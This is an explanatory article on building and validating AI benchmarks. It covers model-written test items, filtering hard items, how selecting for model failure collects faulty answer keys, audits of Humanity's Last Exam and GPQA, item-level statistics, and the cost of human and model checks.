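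The forced-choice results are stronger evidence of an effect specific to models. The forced-choice validators rejected about as many pairs as the three-person panel, but the pairs they rejected were another 6 to 10 points harder. The difference was statistically significant for three of the four.

The result also depends on the validators' instructions. In a later test, the validators saw which sentence was supposed to be better, much as they would in an ordinary validity check, and judged whether most native speakers would agree. The rejected pairs were still 14 to 19 points harder for the ten models, but the difference from a single human judge was no longer significant.

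### The Dutch replication and its limits

Tang and Qu repeated the study on 756 Dutch pairs from BLiMP-NL, fixing the validators, test-takers, filters and criteria for success before seeing any results. The supported pairs that the filter rejected using Gemini's ratings were 13.4 points harder than those it accepted (95% interval 5.4 to 21.1). Filtering raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than random deletion did, a smaller gain than in the original study because the filter rejected fewer pairs.

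In Dutch, as in English, human and model filtering gave almost the same average accuracy, so only the Quebec French data showed a clear difference between them. The comparison with human judges was also weaker. For all seven validators, the pairs that models rejected were harder than those a single person rejected, but the difference was significant for only one validator. This comparison is less direct because the Dutch judges rated sentences one at a time rather than in pairs.

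The ten models tested were small, and much larger models may fail on different pairs. Because the study is correlational, it doesn't explain why validators reject the pairs on which models fail. Tang and Qu suggest that the validators and the tested models learned from similar text, so the same sentences are unusual for both, perhaps because they contain rare words. They recommend sending rejected pairs to human judges instead of deleting them.

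Grammar judgements may also be a special case. *Proof2Hybrid* (2025), which describes a method for turning mathematical proofs and definitions into test items, argues that a model filter will not discard hard material. When its models could not follow a proof, they found no fault in it and approved it. A faulty item could pass for the same reason.

The two findings are compatible because the validators did different tasks. A validator that must choose an answer rejects a valid item whenever it answers incorrectly, which removes the items that are hardest for it. Those items may be kept if the validator only looks for mistakes.

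### High marks from model judges

Test builders also ask models to rate a finished test. Xiao and colleagues had four models rate 200 of the 2,703 microscopy questions from 1 to 5 for scientific accuracy, clarity, quality of the options, correctness of the answer and overall quality. The average ratings were 3.86 from GPT-5.5, 4.10 from Claude Opus 4.7, 4.47 from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.71 from Qwen 3.6 Max. Xiao and colleagues report an overall average of 4.08, but the four averages above have a mean of 4.29. They regard the ratings as strong evidence of near-expert quality.

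The marks are more useful for comparing aspects of the test than for measuring its quality. All four judges gave their lowest mark to clarity, so the wording probably needs work. But the judges differed by 0.85 points on the same questions, and there were no human-written questions or human marks for comparison. An average of 4.29 therefore doesn't show whether an expert would approve 70% of the questions or 95%.

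A comparison of model-written items with human-written ones is inconclusive if the judges also wrote the model-written items. In *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), for example, the two models that gave model-generated tasks higher marks than human-made ones had also generated the model-generated tasks.

GPT-5.5's results on the microscopy test show how different rating a question is from answering it. The model rated the correctness of the answers 4.03 out of 5 on average, but when it took the test itself, it chose exactly the options in the key on only 55% of the questions. It may have recognised the right answers once it saw them, or accepted keys that it should have questioned. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, or that the model would miss almost half of the questions.

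## Can model-written items be made hard and stay valid?

Gill and colleagues chose GPT-4 Turbo's prompts by the share of valid items they produced, so their study could not show how hard the items might have been had they aimed for difficulty. Other teams have aimed for it, and several produced tests on which models score lower than on human-written ones. There is weaker evidence that these harder tests are also valid. In most cases, a model checked the items, or people checked a sample that provides little evidence about the hardest ones. Selecting items because models fail them also selects faulty items, whether people or models wrote them.

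### Questions about documents that the test-taker does not see

Giving the generator a source document is one way to get harder items. In *YourBench*, Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025) rebuilt seven MMLU subjects, including astronomy and anatomy, from a few Wikipedia pages each. Their software splits a document into passages and gives each passage, with a summary of the whole document, to several language models. The models write questions and answers and quote supporting text for each answer. The software drops questions whose quotations do not closely match the passage and merges near-duplicates. Rebuilding all seven subjects cost less than $15.

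Models scored lower on the new questions than on the originals, and the paper reports that their average scores put them in exactly the same order on both versions. For individual pairs of model and subject, however, the correlation between the versions was only 0.38, so the rebuilt test is a poor guide to a model's ability in a single subject such as anatomy. The matching order is also a little unclear, because the team tested eight models on seven subjects but calculated the correlation behind it from seven data points. Either the team left out one model or the points are subjects rather than models.

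Three trained annotators, from a pool of twenty, judged each of about 2,000 questions from the same software. They found about 85% clear, sensible and answerable from the source. But those questions came from a separate collection of documents published after March 1, 2025, not from the MMLU rebuild. If 15% of the rebuilt questions were also faulty and no model got them right, a model that would score 80% on sound questions would score 68% overall. Faults alone could make the rebuild look considerably harder. Checking the quotations does not rule this out, because a genuine quotation may fail to support the answer.

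The share of questions that annotators judged valid also varied with the model that wrote them. It was highest for OpenAI's o3-mini, at 96%, but that model's questions covered a narrow range and were often routine. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the most varied questions, and Shashidhar and colleagues suggest that such variety may slightly reduce validity.

Writing questions from source documents does not guarantee that they are hard. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, generated questions from the passages behind six existing question sets. The new questions ranked models almost exactly as the old ones did (a rank correlation of 0.97), but models scored slightly higher on the new ones. Some generators included so much background in a question that it became easier to answer. However, a model had rewritten most of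 the human questions and supplied their wrong options, so the comparison is not purely between human-written and model-written questions.

### A search for topics that models know little about

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to search for difficult topics instead of difficult questions. GPT-4 Turbo proposes five topics within a subject such as history. To exclude obscure topics, the software discards any whose Wikipedia article has fewer than 500,000 views. GPT-4 Turbo then writes 50 questions per topic from relevant articles, and other models try to answer them without the articles. Using these scores, GPT-4 Turbo proposes five more topics, for up to eight rounds. Besides difficulty, the final choice of topic favours tests that spread out the models' scores and rank the models in an unexpected order.

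One of the chosen topics was Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. Google's Gemini Pro had an average rank of 6 on the human-written economics tests but ranked 16th of 17 models on this topic.

Li and colleagues measure difficulty by the error rate of the best model:

| Source of the questions | Economics | History |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written (MMLU) | 5.6% | 10.3% |
| AutoBencher, without scores from earlier rounds | 20.6% | 25.7% |
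| AutoBencher, full search | 32.1% | 44.0% |
| AutoBencher, without Wikipedia articles | 0% | Not reported |

The last row is the most informative. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote economics questions from memory, the best models answered all of them correctly and the median model scored 95%. When it was given the articles, it wrote questions that the best model missed almost a third of the time. Questions that people wrote on the topics AutoBencher had found were also harder than the existing benchmarks, so much of the gain in difficulty comes from the choice of topic.

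Crowdworkers checked the answer keys against the Wikipedia text and found 93% to 97% of them correct in history, economics and science. This is weak evidence that each question has only one good answer. One item asks what happened to the ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, in the Permian-Triassic extinction. The answer key says that they had already suffered a selective extinction ten million years earlier. A reader with the article can confirm this, but a model that answers that they nearly died out may be marked wrong.

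The test conditions also made the items harder, because the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. One mathematics item asks for the probability of rolling a one on a die and then flipping tails, which a current model would solve immediately.

AutoBencher does have one safeguard against faulty items. It uses a first set of 50 questions to pick a topic, and GPT-4 Turbo then writes several hundred new questions on that topic for the final test. A wrong answer key in the first set may make a topic look harder than it is, but the models' failure on that item does not put it in the final test.

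### Asking for harder and harder questions

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchMaker, a system that generates questions from a description of the ability to test, without needing any documents. Its generator, usually GPT-4o mini, answers each of its own questions several times, and the share of answers that differ from the answer key is the question's difficulty label. To get a harder question, the system shows the generator its hardest questions so far and gives it advice such as adding more steps of reasoning.

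The team added the parts of the system one at a time and tested each version on competition mathematics, with the human-written benchmark MATH for comparison. A model, Qwen-Plus, scored validity, and the scale sets the human benchmark at 1:

| Version | Validity score | Error rate on the hardest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.67 | 64% |
| With measures to vary the questions | 0.62 | 63% |
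| With checks of each step and of the key | 1.02 | 52% |
| With its hardest questions as examples | 0.99 | 68% |
| With advice on difficulty (full system) | 0.93 | 77% |
| MATH (human-written) | 1.00 | 75% |

Validity and apparent difficulty moved in opposite directions. Checking the answer keys made the hardest fifth of items look easier, and Yuan and colleagues think this is because models were no longer marked wrong for correct answers. The last two steps raised the error rate by 25 points while the validity score fell by 0.09. Most of the rise in errors probably comes from real difficulty, but new faults in the items may account for some of it.

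BenchMaker's difficulty label cannot by itself distinguish a hard item from one with a wrong answer key. If GPT-4o mini writes a wrong key and then solves the question correctly every time, all its answers differ from the key and the item gets the highest possible difficulty. To catch such cases, BenchMaker has the model compare the reasoning behind the key with the reasoning behind its most common answer and pick the better one.

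The scores of 12 models on BenchMaker's tests had an average correlation of 0.953 with their scores on human-written benchmarks in mathematics, language understanding and commonsense reasoning. With the simple prompt, the correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.85. A high correlation does not show that the two sets of scores are at similar levels, because it would be the same if every model scored 20 points higher on one of the tests.

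Qwen-Plus, which produced the validity scores, gave lower scores to harder MATH problems, even though the team assumed that all the MATH problems were faultless. It reasoned at greater length about the harder ones, and the team suspects that this gave it more chances to make mistakes. The scores in the table are statistically corrected for the length of its reasoning. The team also inspected 80 random items and found six faulty (7.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 15%). Qwen-Plus flagged five of the 80, but only three of those were among the six. A random sample of 80 contains few of the hardest items, which are the most likely to be faulty.

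### AutoSciBench: build a task, watch it fail, revise it

AutoSciBench, which Kim and colleagues published in October 2026, goes further by revising each task until a model fails it. The tasks are for agents, models that can open files and run code. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each went through the whole process separately and produced 50 tasks in each of three fields: computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging.

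Each task starts from a plan of what to test, called the *concept*, and a plan of how to test it, called the *recipe*. The concept covers the scientific topic, the kind of data and the operations an agent has to perform. The recipe covers which data to use, what the question reveals and how to compute the answer key. In one example, the concept is to predict a crystal's structure from the sizes of its ions. The recipe is to choose a compound, put the ion sizes and the classification rules in two files, and ask for the type of structure without giving any formulas.

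The model builds the files, runs code to compute the key and writes the question. It then attempts the task three times without seeing the key. The same model then judges from these attempts whether the task has a single checkable answer. A checkable task is easy if all valid attempts succeed, moderate if some do and hard if none do. Unless the task is both checkable and hard, the model revises the recipe. After four unsuccessful revisions in a row, it also changes the concept. This can continue for up to ten rounds. The final benchmark includes one version of each task, preferably a hard one.

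One revised task involved DNA barcodes, short sequences that label the original molecules in a sample. The agent had to work out how many barcodes there were originally. In the first version, it only needed to count the different sequences in the file. The revised file contained reading errors like those of real sequencing machines, so some sequences were damaged copies of others. In all three attempts, the agent counted the damaged copies as separate barcodes.

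Most first drafts were easy, and the share of hard tasks grew over the rounds. The model also wrote notes on what had worked and used them to plan later concepts. In a materials science experiment with Opus 4.8, these notes lowered the success rate of the attempts from 67% to 35%. A task cost $22 to $58 with Opus 4.8 and about $110 with GPT-5.6 Sol, while a BenchMaker item costs about half a cent.

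Ten models then took the finished tests (verifiability is a rating from 1 to 5):

| Measure | Human-made | By Opus 4.8 | By GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, computational biology | 79.8% | 57.4% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy, materials science | 95.7% | 70.2% | 77.6% |
| Accuracy, clinical imaging | Not comparable | 71.1% | 74.5% |
| Verifiability, computational biology | 2.43 | 3.08 | 4.08 |
| Verifiability, materials science | 4.76 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
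| Verifiability, clinical imaging | 2.38 | 2.99 | 3.60 |

The abstract reports that accuracy fell by 22.4 percentage points in biology and 25.5 in materials science, but both figures are for Opus 4.8's tasks. On GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks, accuracy fell by 5.7 and 18.1 points. For six of the ten models, the biology scores on the human-made tasks came from a public leaderboard and used a different or unreported level of reasoning effort. For the other four models, the falls in biology were similar, at about 25 points on Opus 4.8's tasks and 6 on GPT-5.6 Sol's.

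### What is known about the validity of these tasks

Only Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the models that generated the AutoSciBench tasks, rated them; no human experts did. The models rated verifiability, scientific usefulness and suitability for testing agents, and on average they preferred the generated tasks in all three fields. Opus 4.8 gave higher average ratings to GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks than to its own, so the models were not simply favouring their own work, but both may be biased towards the kind of task that a model writes.

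The averages also hide that, in materials science, both generated sets scored clearly lower than the human-made set on verifiability, the criterion closest to validity. The generated sets came out ahead overall because the human-made tasks scored only about 1.5 on each of the other two criteria. In biology, the human-made tasks may have scored low on verifiability because some require outside resources, and the judges had to consider whether the supplied files were enough. The judges saw the questions and files but not the answer keys, so even a perfect rating would not show that a key was correct.

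Later models provide better evidence. GPT-6 Astra answered 94.0% of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks correctly, 15.1 points more than Sol itself. Claude Opus 5 answered 81.8% of Opus 4.8's tasks correctly, 19.5 points more than Opus 4.8. These gains show how quickly the tasks become easier for newer models. They are also evidence that the answer keys are correct, because a model that solves a task independently will seldom arrive at a wrong key. Unless the later models repeated their predecessors' mistakes, at most about 6% of the keys can be wrong for Sol's tasks and about 18% for Opus 4.8's.

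### Why selecting for failure collects broken items

A filter that keeps what models get wrong will keep most wrong keys. Suppose that 5% of draft items are faulty and that models fail 90% of these. The share of faulty items among those that pass the filter then depends on how many valid items the models fail:

| Valid items that models fail | Faulty share of the items kept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
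| 10% | 32% |
| 2% | 70% |

The problem therefore gets worse as models improve, even if the drafts stay equally good. In *BenchBench*, too, the automatic checks removed more of the items that models wrote to trick other models.

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 18 existing benchmarks of questions about images. Twelve models took all 23,250 items, and all twelve were marked wrong on 695 of them. Manual checks found that 27.8% of these (about 193) were defective. Some had a wrong answer key, some were ambiguous or lacked the evidence needed for an answer, and in others the automatic grader could not recognise a correct answer, for example because of rounding.

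The researchers then built a smaller benchmark from the same pool. They removed items that models could often answer without the image and items that nearly all the models solved, which left 8,831. Five models reviewed the suspicious items in two rounds, and human experts inspected every item that at least three of the five considered faulty. The experts confirmed 1,569 defects, or about 18% of the remaining items. The true share may be higher, because the experts did not see items whose faults most of the five models missed.

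Still, nearly three quarters of the items that no model solved had no confirmed defect. Many of them are presumably just hard, so a low score is a reason to inspect an item rather than delete it. The ranking of 27 models on the final 7,262 items was almost the same as on the full pool, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known benchmark whose questions were selected because models failed them, although people wrote the questions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (2026) describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. A contributor could submit a question only if several leading models failed it. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions met this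 standard. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped select the 2,500 in the public set. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had involved a faulty question, and the models had failed on all of these, faulty questions would have made up 27% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. The reviewers would have had to catch most of them.

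FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and a group of experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers (95% interval about 25% to 33%). *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the literature supported about half of the answers and that the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to the rule for selecting questions. The benchmark's original review may also have been too light. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the benchmark's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed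 its audit.

The organisers responded by doing their own check and revised their paper by September 2025. They estimated that about 18% of answers in a health-focused subset were disputed, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed. The second figure is close to the audit's. The estimate depends on how much expert agreement an answer key needs, which is open to debate in fields where the literature is divided. The organisers also held a public review period to collect corrections. The higher scores after the corrections in *HLE-Verified* suggest that part of the benchmark's difficulty had come from faults in its items.

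The five models in the first evaluation scored between 2.7% and 8.5%, and the organisers acknowledge that these low scores are partly a result of the design. Scores just above zero can come from luck, because a model that failed a question during filtering may guess it correctly the next time. They therefore advise against reading small changes near zero as progress.

### Items built against a particular model

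In a 2021 position paper, *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Samuel Bowman and George Dahl argued that collecting items on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. It can leave out abilities that the task requires, because the model used to select the items already has them. It also favors models that differ from that one, since a new model can score well just by making its mistakes on different items.

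Keeping only the items that one model fails can make two equally good models look very different. Suppose two models each answer 80% of the draft items correctly and their errors are independent. If a builder keeps only the items that the first model fails, the first model scores 0% and the second still scores 80%. This gap appears because the builder has removed all the items that only the second model fails.

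One response is to keep replacing the target model. On Dynabench, a platform from the same period, people write items that fool the current model, and later rounds use a stronger one. Another is to filter with several models at once, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did, so that an item has to exploit a weakness they share. As a third defence, Kim and colleagues note that AutoSciBench's tasks were also hard for models that had played no part in making them.

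That defence is only partly successful, because the results also reveal a penalty for the model used as the filter. These are average accuracies over the three fields:

| Model taking the test | Tasks by Opus 4.8 | Tasks by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.3% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| Average of all ten models | 66.2% | 75.4% |

Each model looks worse on the tasks it had to fail during construction. Opus 4.8 is 3.9 points below the average on the tasks it had to fail and 6.9 points above it on the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol had to fail, a difference of about 11 points. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives about 8 points. The order of the two models therefore depends on which one was the filter. The reversal comes mainly from materials science, where Opus 4.8 trails by 23 points on the tasks it had to fail and leads by 13 on the other set.

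This is the opposite of self-bias, because selecting tasks that a model had failed outweighed any advantage it gained from writing them. The size of the penalty is uncertain with only 50 tasks per field, and the two sets also differ in other ways. A benchmark builder can avoid the problem by excluding the filter models from the ranking, although closely related models may still be at a disadvantage.

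## What should a benchmark builder check besides validity?

The 2023 paper "GPQA: A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark" tested the validity and difficulty of its science questions separately, with different people. Its design is still a good starting point, although the best models now answer nearly all the questions correctly.

### GPQA's two gates

A *gate* is a check that an item must pass to enter the benchmark. For GPQA, David Rein and colleagues had specialists in biology, physics and chemistry write 448 four-option questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises how other people did on them. Experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the subject answered 65% correctly. Skilled non-experts with full web access spent more than half an hour per question and answered 34% correctly. Random guessing would give 25%.

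The team then selected 198 questions, called GPQA Diamond. A question qualified only if the expert validators answered it correctly and at most one of three non-experts did, according to Vals AI's archived *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard.

The expert gate tests validity and the non-expert gate tests difficulty. A question with a wrong answer key will usually pass the non-expert gate, because few people choose the option marked correct. It will pass the expert gate only if two experts independently make the same mistake. Humanity's Last Exam also had a strict difficulty gate but checked its answers much less strictly.

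Three non-experts per question are enough for a rough test of difficulty in which a question passes if at most one of them answers it correctly. A four-option question passes 84% of the time if they can only guess, but only 10% of the time if each has an 80% chance of solving it.

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 answered 39% of the Diamond questions correctly. By September 1, 2026, the best score on Vals AI's leaderboard was 95.45%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the top ten models were within 2.3 points of each other. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a higher score, 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA clearly saturated but credits it with remarkable staying power.

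The expert check would work just as well today, but the non-expert check would no longer show that a question is hard for models, because models can now answer questions that skilled people get wrong even with a search engine. A builder now has to measure difficulty directly on models and repeat the test as they improve.

### The same gap on an easy and a harder test

The cost of an easy test shows up when a builder tries to tell two models apart. Suppose they both take a test of 300 easy items and another of 300 harder ones:

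| | Easy test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 94% and 96% | 50% and 60% |
| Gap | 2 points | 10 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.8 points | 4.0 points |
| Gap divided by standard error | 1.1 | 2.5 |

Chance could easily produce the gap on the easy test, but it would seldom produce the one on the harder test. Both gaps nevertheless correspond to almost the same difference in ability. In the Rasch model, a test-taker's ability minus the item's difficulty equals ln(P / (1 − P)). If all the items in a test are equally difficult, the difference in ability between the two models is

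easy test: ln(0.96 / 0.04) − ln(0.94 / 0.06) ≈ 0.43

harder test: ln(0.60 / 0.40) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) ≈ 0.41

The easy test would need about 1,450 items to separate the models as clearly as the harder test does with 300.

These calculations treat the two scores as independent. But both models answer the same items, so a paired test, which counts only the items that exactly one of them solves, is usually more sensitive. Schroeder and colleagues used such a test on their school science questions. Scores of 97% and 94% on 1,078 middle school questions differed significantly, but scores of 97% and 96% on 1,150 high school questions did not.

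### People solve the items first

Validity still comes first. The people who check it should answer each item before they see the key, so that they cannot just accept the key. If experts are wrong 35% of the time, as on GPQA, and their errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, two experts will both agree with a wrong key only about 1% of the time. Real errors cluster on tempting options, so the true figure is higher.

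After answering, the solver sees the answer key and records whether any disagreement comes from the key, the wording or the solver's own mistake. Deleting every item with a disagreement would remove good items too. GPQA Diamond kept only 44% of GPQA's questions, though part of that loss came from requiring that most non-experts answer incorrectly.

Builders can also measure how good their checkers are. *DeepFact* (2026) asked specialists to check claims in reports written by AI research systems. Hidden among these were claims with known answers, some made by inserting errors into genuine sentences. A benchmark builder could similarly plant 20 items with deliberately wrong answer keys. If the checkers catch 14 of them and find faults in 3% of the real items, the true share of faulty items is probably closer to 4%.

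When experts can check only a sample, its size limits how low an error rate they can establish. In *VeRA* (2026), which generates new versions of competition mathematics problems, an audit found no errors in 209 new variants. The true error rate could still be as high as 1.4% (with 95% confidence). Variants of the same original problem share a program that computes their answers, so an error in one may also appear in the others. Counting each of the 149 originals once raises the upper limit on the error rate to 2.0%.

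The hardest items also need their own audit sample. When *VeRA*'s auditors checked problems that the system had made harder, only 1,733 of 2,299 (75%) passed at first, although the audit of ordinary variants was clean. Another 454 passed after repairs. For *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand tutoring videos, three experts checked 300 items drawn at random across all its parts and 60 that looked risky, for example because the automatic validators had given conflicting results. A builder can estimate the overall error rate from the random items and look for faults in the risky ones.

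Some items are too hard even for experts to solve. Epoch AI suggests using unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check, so no human has to solve them first.

### A varied panel of models

After checking validity, a benchmark builder should have a panel of models answer every item, then calculate each item's facility and discrimination. The panel should include weak and strong models from several companies. Near-copies add little information, so *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* excluded models whose patterns of right and wrong answers were too similar, and still had 114 models. Results for the model that wrote the items should go in a separate column, because it may have an advantage on them.

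Ten models are too few to judge the difficulty of a single item. If five of the ten solve an item, its facility (the share of models that solve it) is 0.5 with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.16, and the true value for similar models could be from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even if all ten solve an item, up to a quarter of such models might fail it. Averaging over 300 items gives a steadier estimate for the whole test, but if the ten models are unusually strong, every item will look easier than it is.

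Discrimination is even harder to estimate. If an item's true correlation is 0.3, which is respectable, its measured correlation will be negative about one time in five with ten models, but only about one time in a hundred with 60.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* shows how the number of models in the panel affects the detection of wrong answer keys in real benchmarks. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items had wrong keys. The share was 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. GPT-5.4 classified the keys as right or wrong, so the exact figures depend on its accuracy.

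### Reviewing the suspicious items

People should recheck the items that every model fails and those with negative discrimination. Deleting them automatically would remove good items, since most items that no model solved in the *MMGist* audit had no confirmed defect.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of review for a benchmark of factual knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ten questions about each of roughly 2,200 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers reviewed a fact by hand if four frontier models all failed the same question about it. Of the 237 facts they reviewed, they removed 43 and found the other 194 (82%) sound.

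Calderon and colleagues also examined 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong, and found errors in only three. The sample is small, so the true error rate could be between about 1% and 17%. Still, they found most of the likely errors by reviewing about a tenth of the facts.

In *HLE-Verified*, too, an item that several strong models failed could go back to experts, who looked for unstated assumptions or a wrong answer key. Agreement among the models did not count as proof that a key was right.

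Correlating models' results on an item with their scores on the other items is often enough to detect negative discrimination. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, the 100 items with the lowest correlations contained as many wrong keys as the 100 that the paper's own method ranked highest. Among the top 200, the paper's method did better, with 95% wrong keys compared with 88% for the correlation. It fits two curves to an item's results, one in which very strong models almost always match the key and one in which they never do, and treats the item as suspect if the second curve fits better.

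It also flagged six of 165 GPQA Diamond questions, which the paper treats as sound because experts had checked them. Weak models answered these six almost at random and were sometimes right, while strong models chose the same plausible wrong option. A wrong answer key produces the same pattern, so only someone who knows the subject can tell whether the key is wrong.

### Rankings with a second generator

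A benchmark's ranking should not depend on which model wrote the items. On the AutoSciBench tasks, two models swapped places in the ranking depending on which of them had built the set. To check for this, a builder can have a second model, preferably from another company, write a parallel set to the same plan, then give both sets to the panel.

Some changes in rank will be due to chance. Suppose two generators each write 150 items, and two models have true accuracies of 94% and 96%. The models will rank in different orders on the two sets about a third of the time, even if the generators are equally good. With accuracies of 50% and 60%, this happens about 8% of the time. To estimate how much disagreement to expect by chance, the builder can pool the 300 items and split them randomly in half many times. The choice of generator affects the ranking if splitting the items by generator changes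 the ranking more than nearly all the random splits do.

Even existing tests of the same subject can rank models very differently. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) found that the best models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could fall almost to the bottom on related items from HellaSwag. The HellaSwag items have a different format and ask for the continuation of a passage, so the two sets differ in more than who wrote them.

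### Publishing results item by item

Running the panel produces a table of which model solved which item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that researchers should publish such data by default, along with the item text, the exact input and settings, and the models' responses. To show that this is practical, the team built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

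Others can then repeat the statistics when stronger models appear, and find problems that a total score hides. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, one model agreed with 78% of the answer keys on items that the analysis flagged as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. The first model may have trained on the benchmark's answers, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such tests.

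One objection to publishing items is that it helps future models memorise them. The OpenEval team replies that developers need to know which items exist to remove them from training data, and that builders can hold some items back, restrict access or delay the release. A builder could also publish only a table of which items each model got right. That would be enough to calculate facility and discrimination, but outsiders could not read a suspicious item to see what is wrong with it.

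Another objection is the work involved. The responses already exist, so nobody has to run the models again, but someone has to convert and check the files. The paper acknowledges that combining data from many groups also takes continuing effort.

### When a validity gate is enough

Some tests do not need hard items. A regression test checks whether a new version of a model can still do what the old one could, so the expected score is close to 100%. If a model passes all 300 items, its failure rate on similar items is probably below 1%. Validity matters even more here than in a comparison between models. If a model truly fails 1% of the items and another 2% have wrong answer keys, about two thirds of the reported failures are false alarms.

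A test of a required minimum skill is similar. A school that wants a science tutor needs to know whether a model is good enough, and it may not care which of five good models is best. The questions by Schroeder and colleagues were too easy to separate the strongest models, but Llama 3.1 8B still answered about one in five incorrectly. Such a test should include items that a model without the skill would fail, which a builder can confirm by running one or two weak models.

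A minimum difficulty requirement makes no sense for surveys of model behaviour, such as the 2022 questions about seeking power, because "hard" has no clear meaning there. The builder should still compare results across wordings and writers, since the human-written and model-written versions of those questions gave very different results.

### Coverage before difficulty

A benchmark builder can reasonably choose not to treat difficulty as a goal. If models have the ability a test is meant to measure, they should score high. Selecting hard items may also replace ordinary uses of that ability with unusual ones. On this view, a builder should first check that the items cover the ability and that the scores reflect it.

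Diddee and colleagues show how uneven coverage can be. Their tool searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for items relevant to a described use. When they changed a search from Python programming to Go programming, it found far fewer items. A high "programming" score may therefore show little about a model's ability in Go, and adding harder Python questions would not fix that.

Checking items one at a time cannot reveal which questions are missing. The teacher who reviewed 240 questions from the school science benchmark noticed that none had a diagram or graph and none asked pupils to interpret data, although some of the standards require these skills.

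The argument for coverage is convincing about the order of work. A builder should decide how many items each topic and skill needs before writing any, then apply the difficulty gate within each group. A gate applied to the whole test at once could remove nearly all the items on topics that models have mastered, and the test would no longer measure what the builder planned. If all the items in a group are easy, the builder can keep a few and report that models have mastered that material.

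But coverage alone does not ensure that a benchmark can distinguish between models. If two models score 94% and 96%, even a perfectly balanced test needs far more than 300 items to show which is better.

### What each check costs

GPQA's non-expert gate was expensive. Three people spending half an hour on each of 448 questions adds up to more than 670 hours. The following estimates are for 300 items, and they assume that an expert needs 20 minutes to solve an item, that a panel has 60 models, and that 15% of the items need a second look by two experts for half an hour each:

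| Check | Human time | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts solve each item | 200 hours | None |
| Three non-experts try each item | 450 hours | None |
| The panel answers each item | A few hours | 18,000 |
| Experts review suspicious items | 45 hours | None |
| A second generator writes 150 more items, which two experts solve | 100 hours | 9,000 |
| The builder publishes item-level results | A day or two | None |

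Model answers are cheap by comparison. Running one model on 300 questions costs at most about $155 at the token counts and prices Vals AI lists for GPQA, even if every token is billed at the higher output price. Running all 37 models in its top 40 that have complete figures would cost about $1,400. Other formats can cost much more. Epoch AI expects the next useful benchmarks to involve images, longer tasks, answers that are hard to grade or problems beyond human experts, and warns that such benchmarks take more time and money to build.

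The model panel costs much less than the experts, so it makes sense to run it on the drafts first. The builder can then drop most of the items that nearly every model solves, keeping enough for coverage, and have the experts review the rest. The builder still needs the experts, because a larger share of the remaining items will be faulty. The non-expert gate is the easiest to give up, since the model panel measures difficulty more directly at a fraction of the cost.
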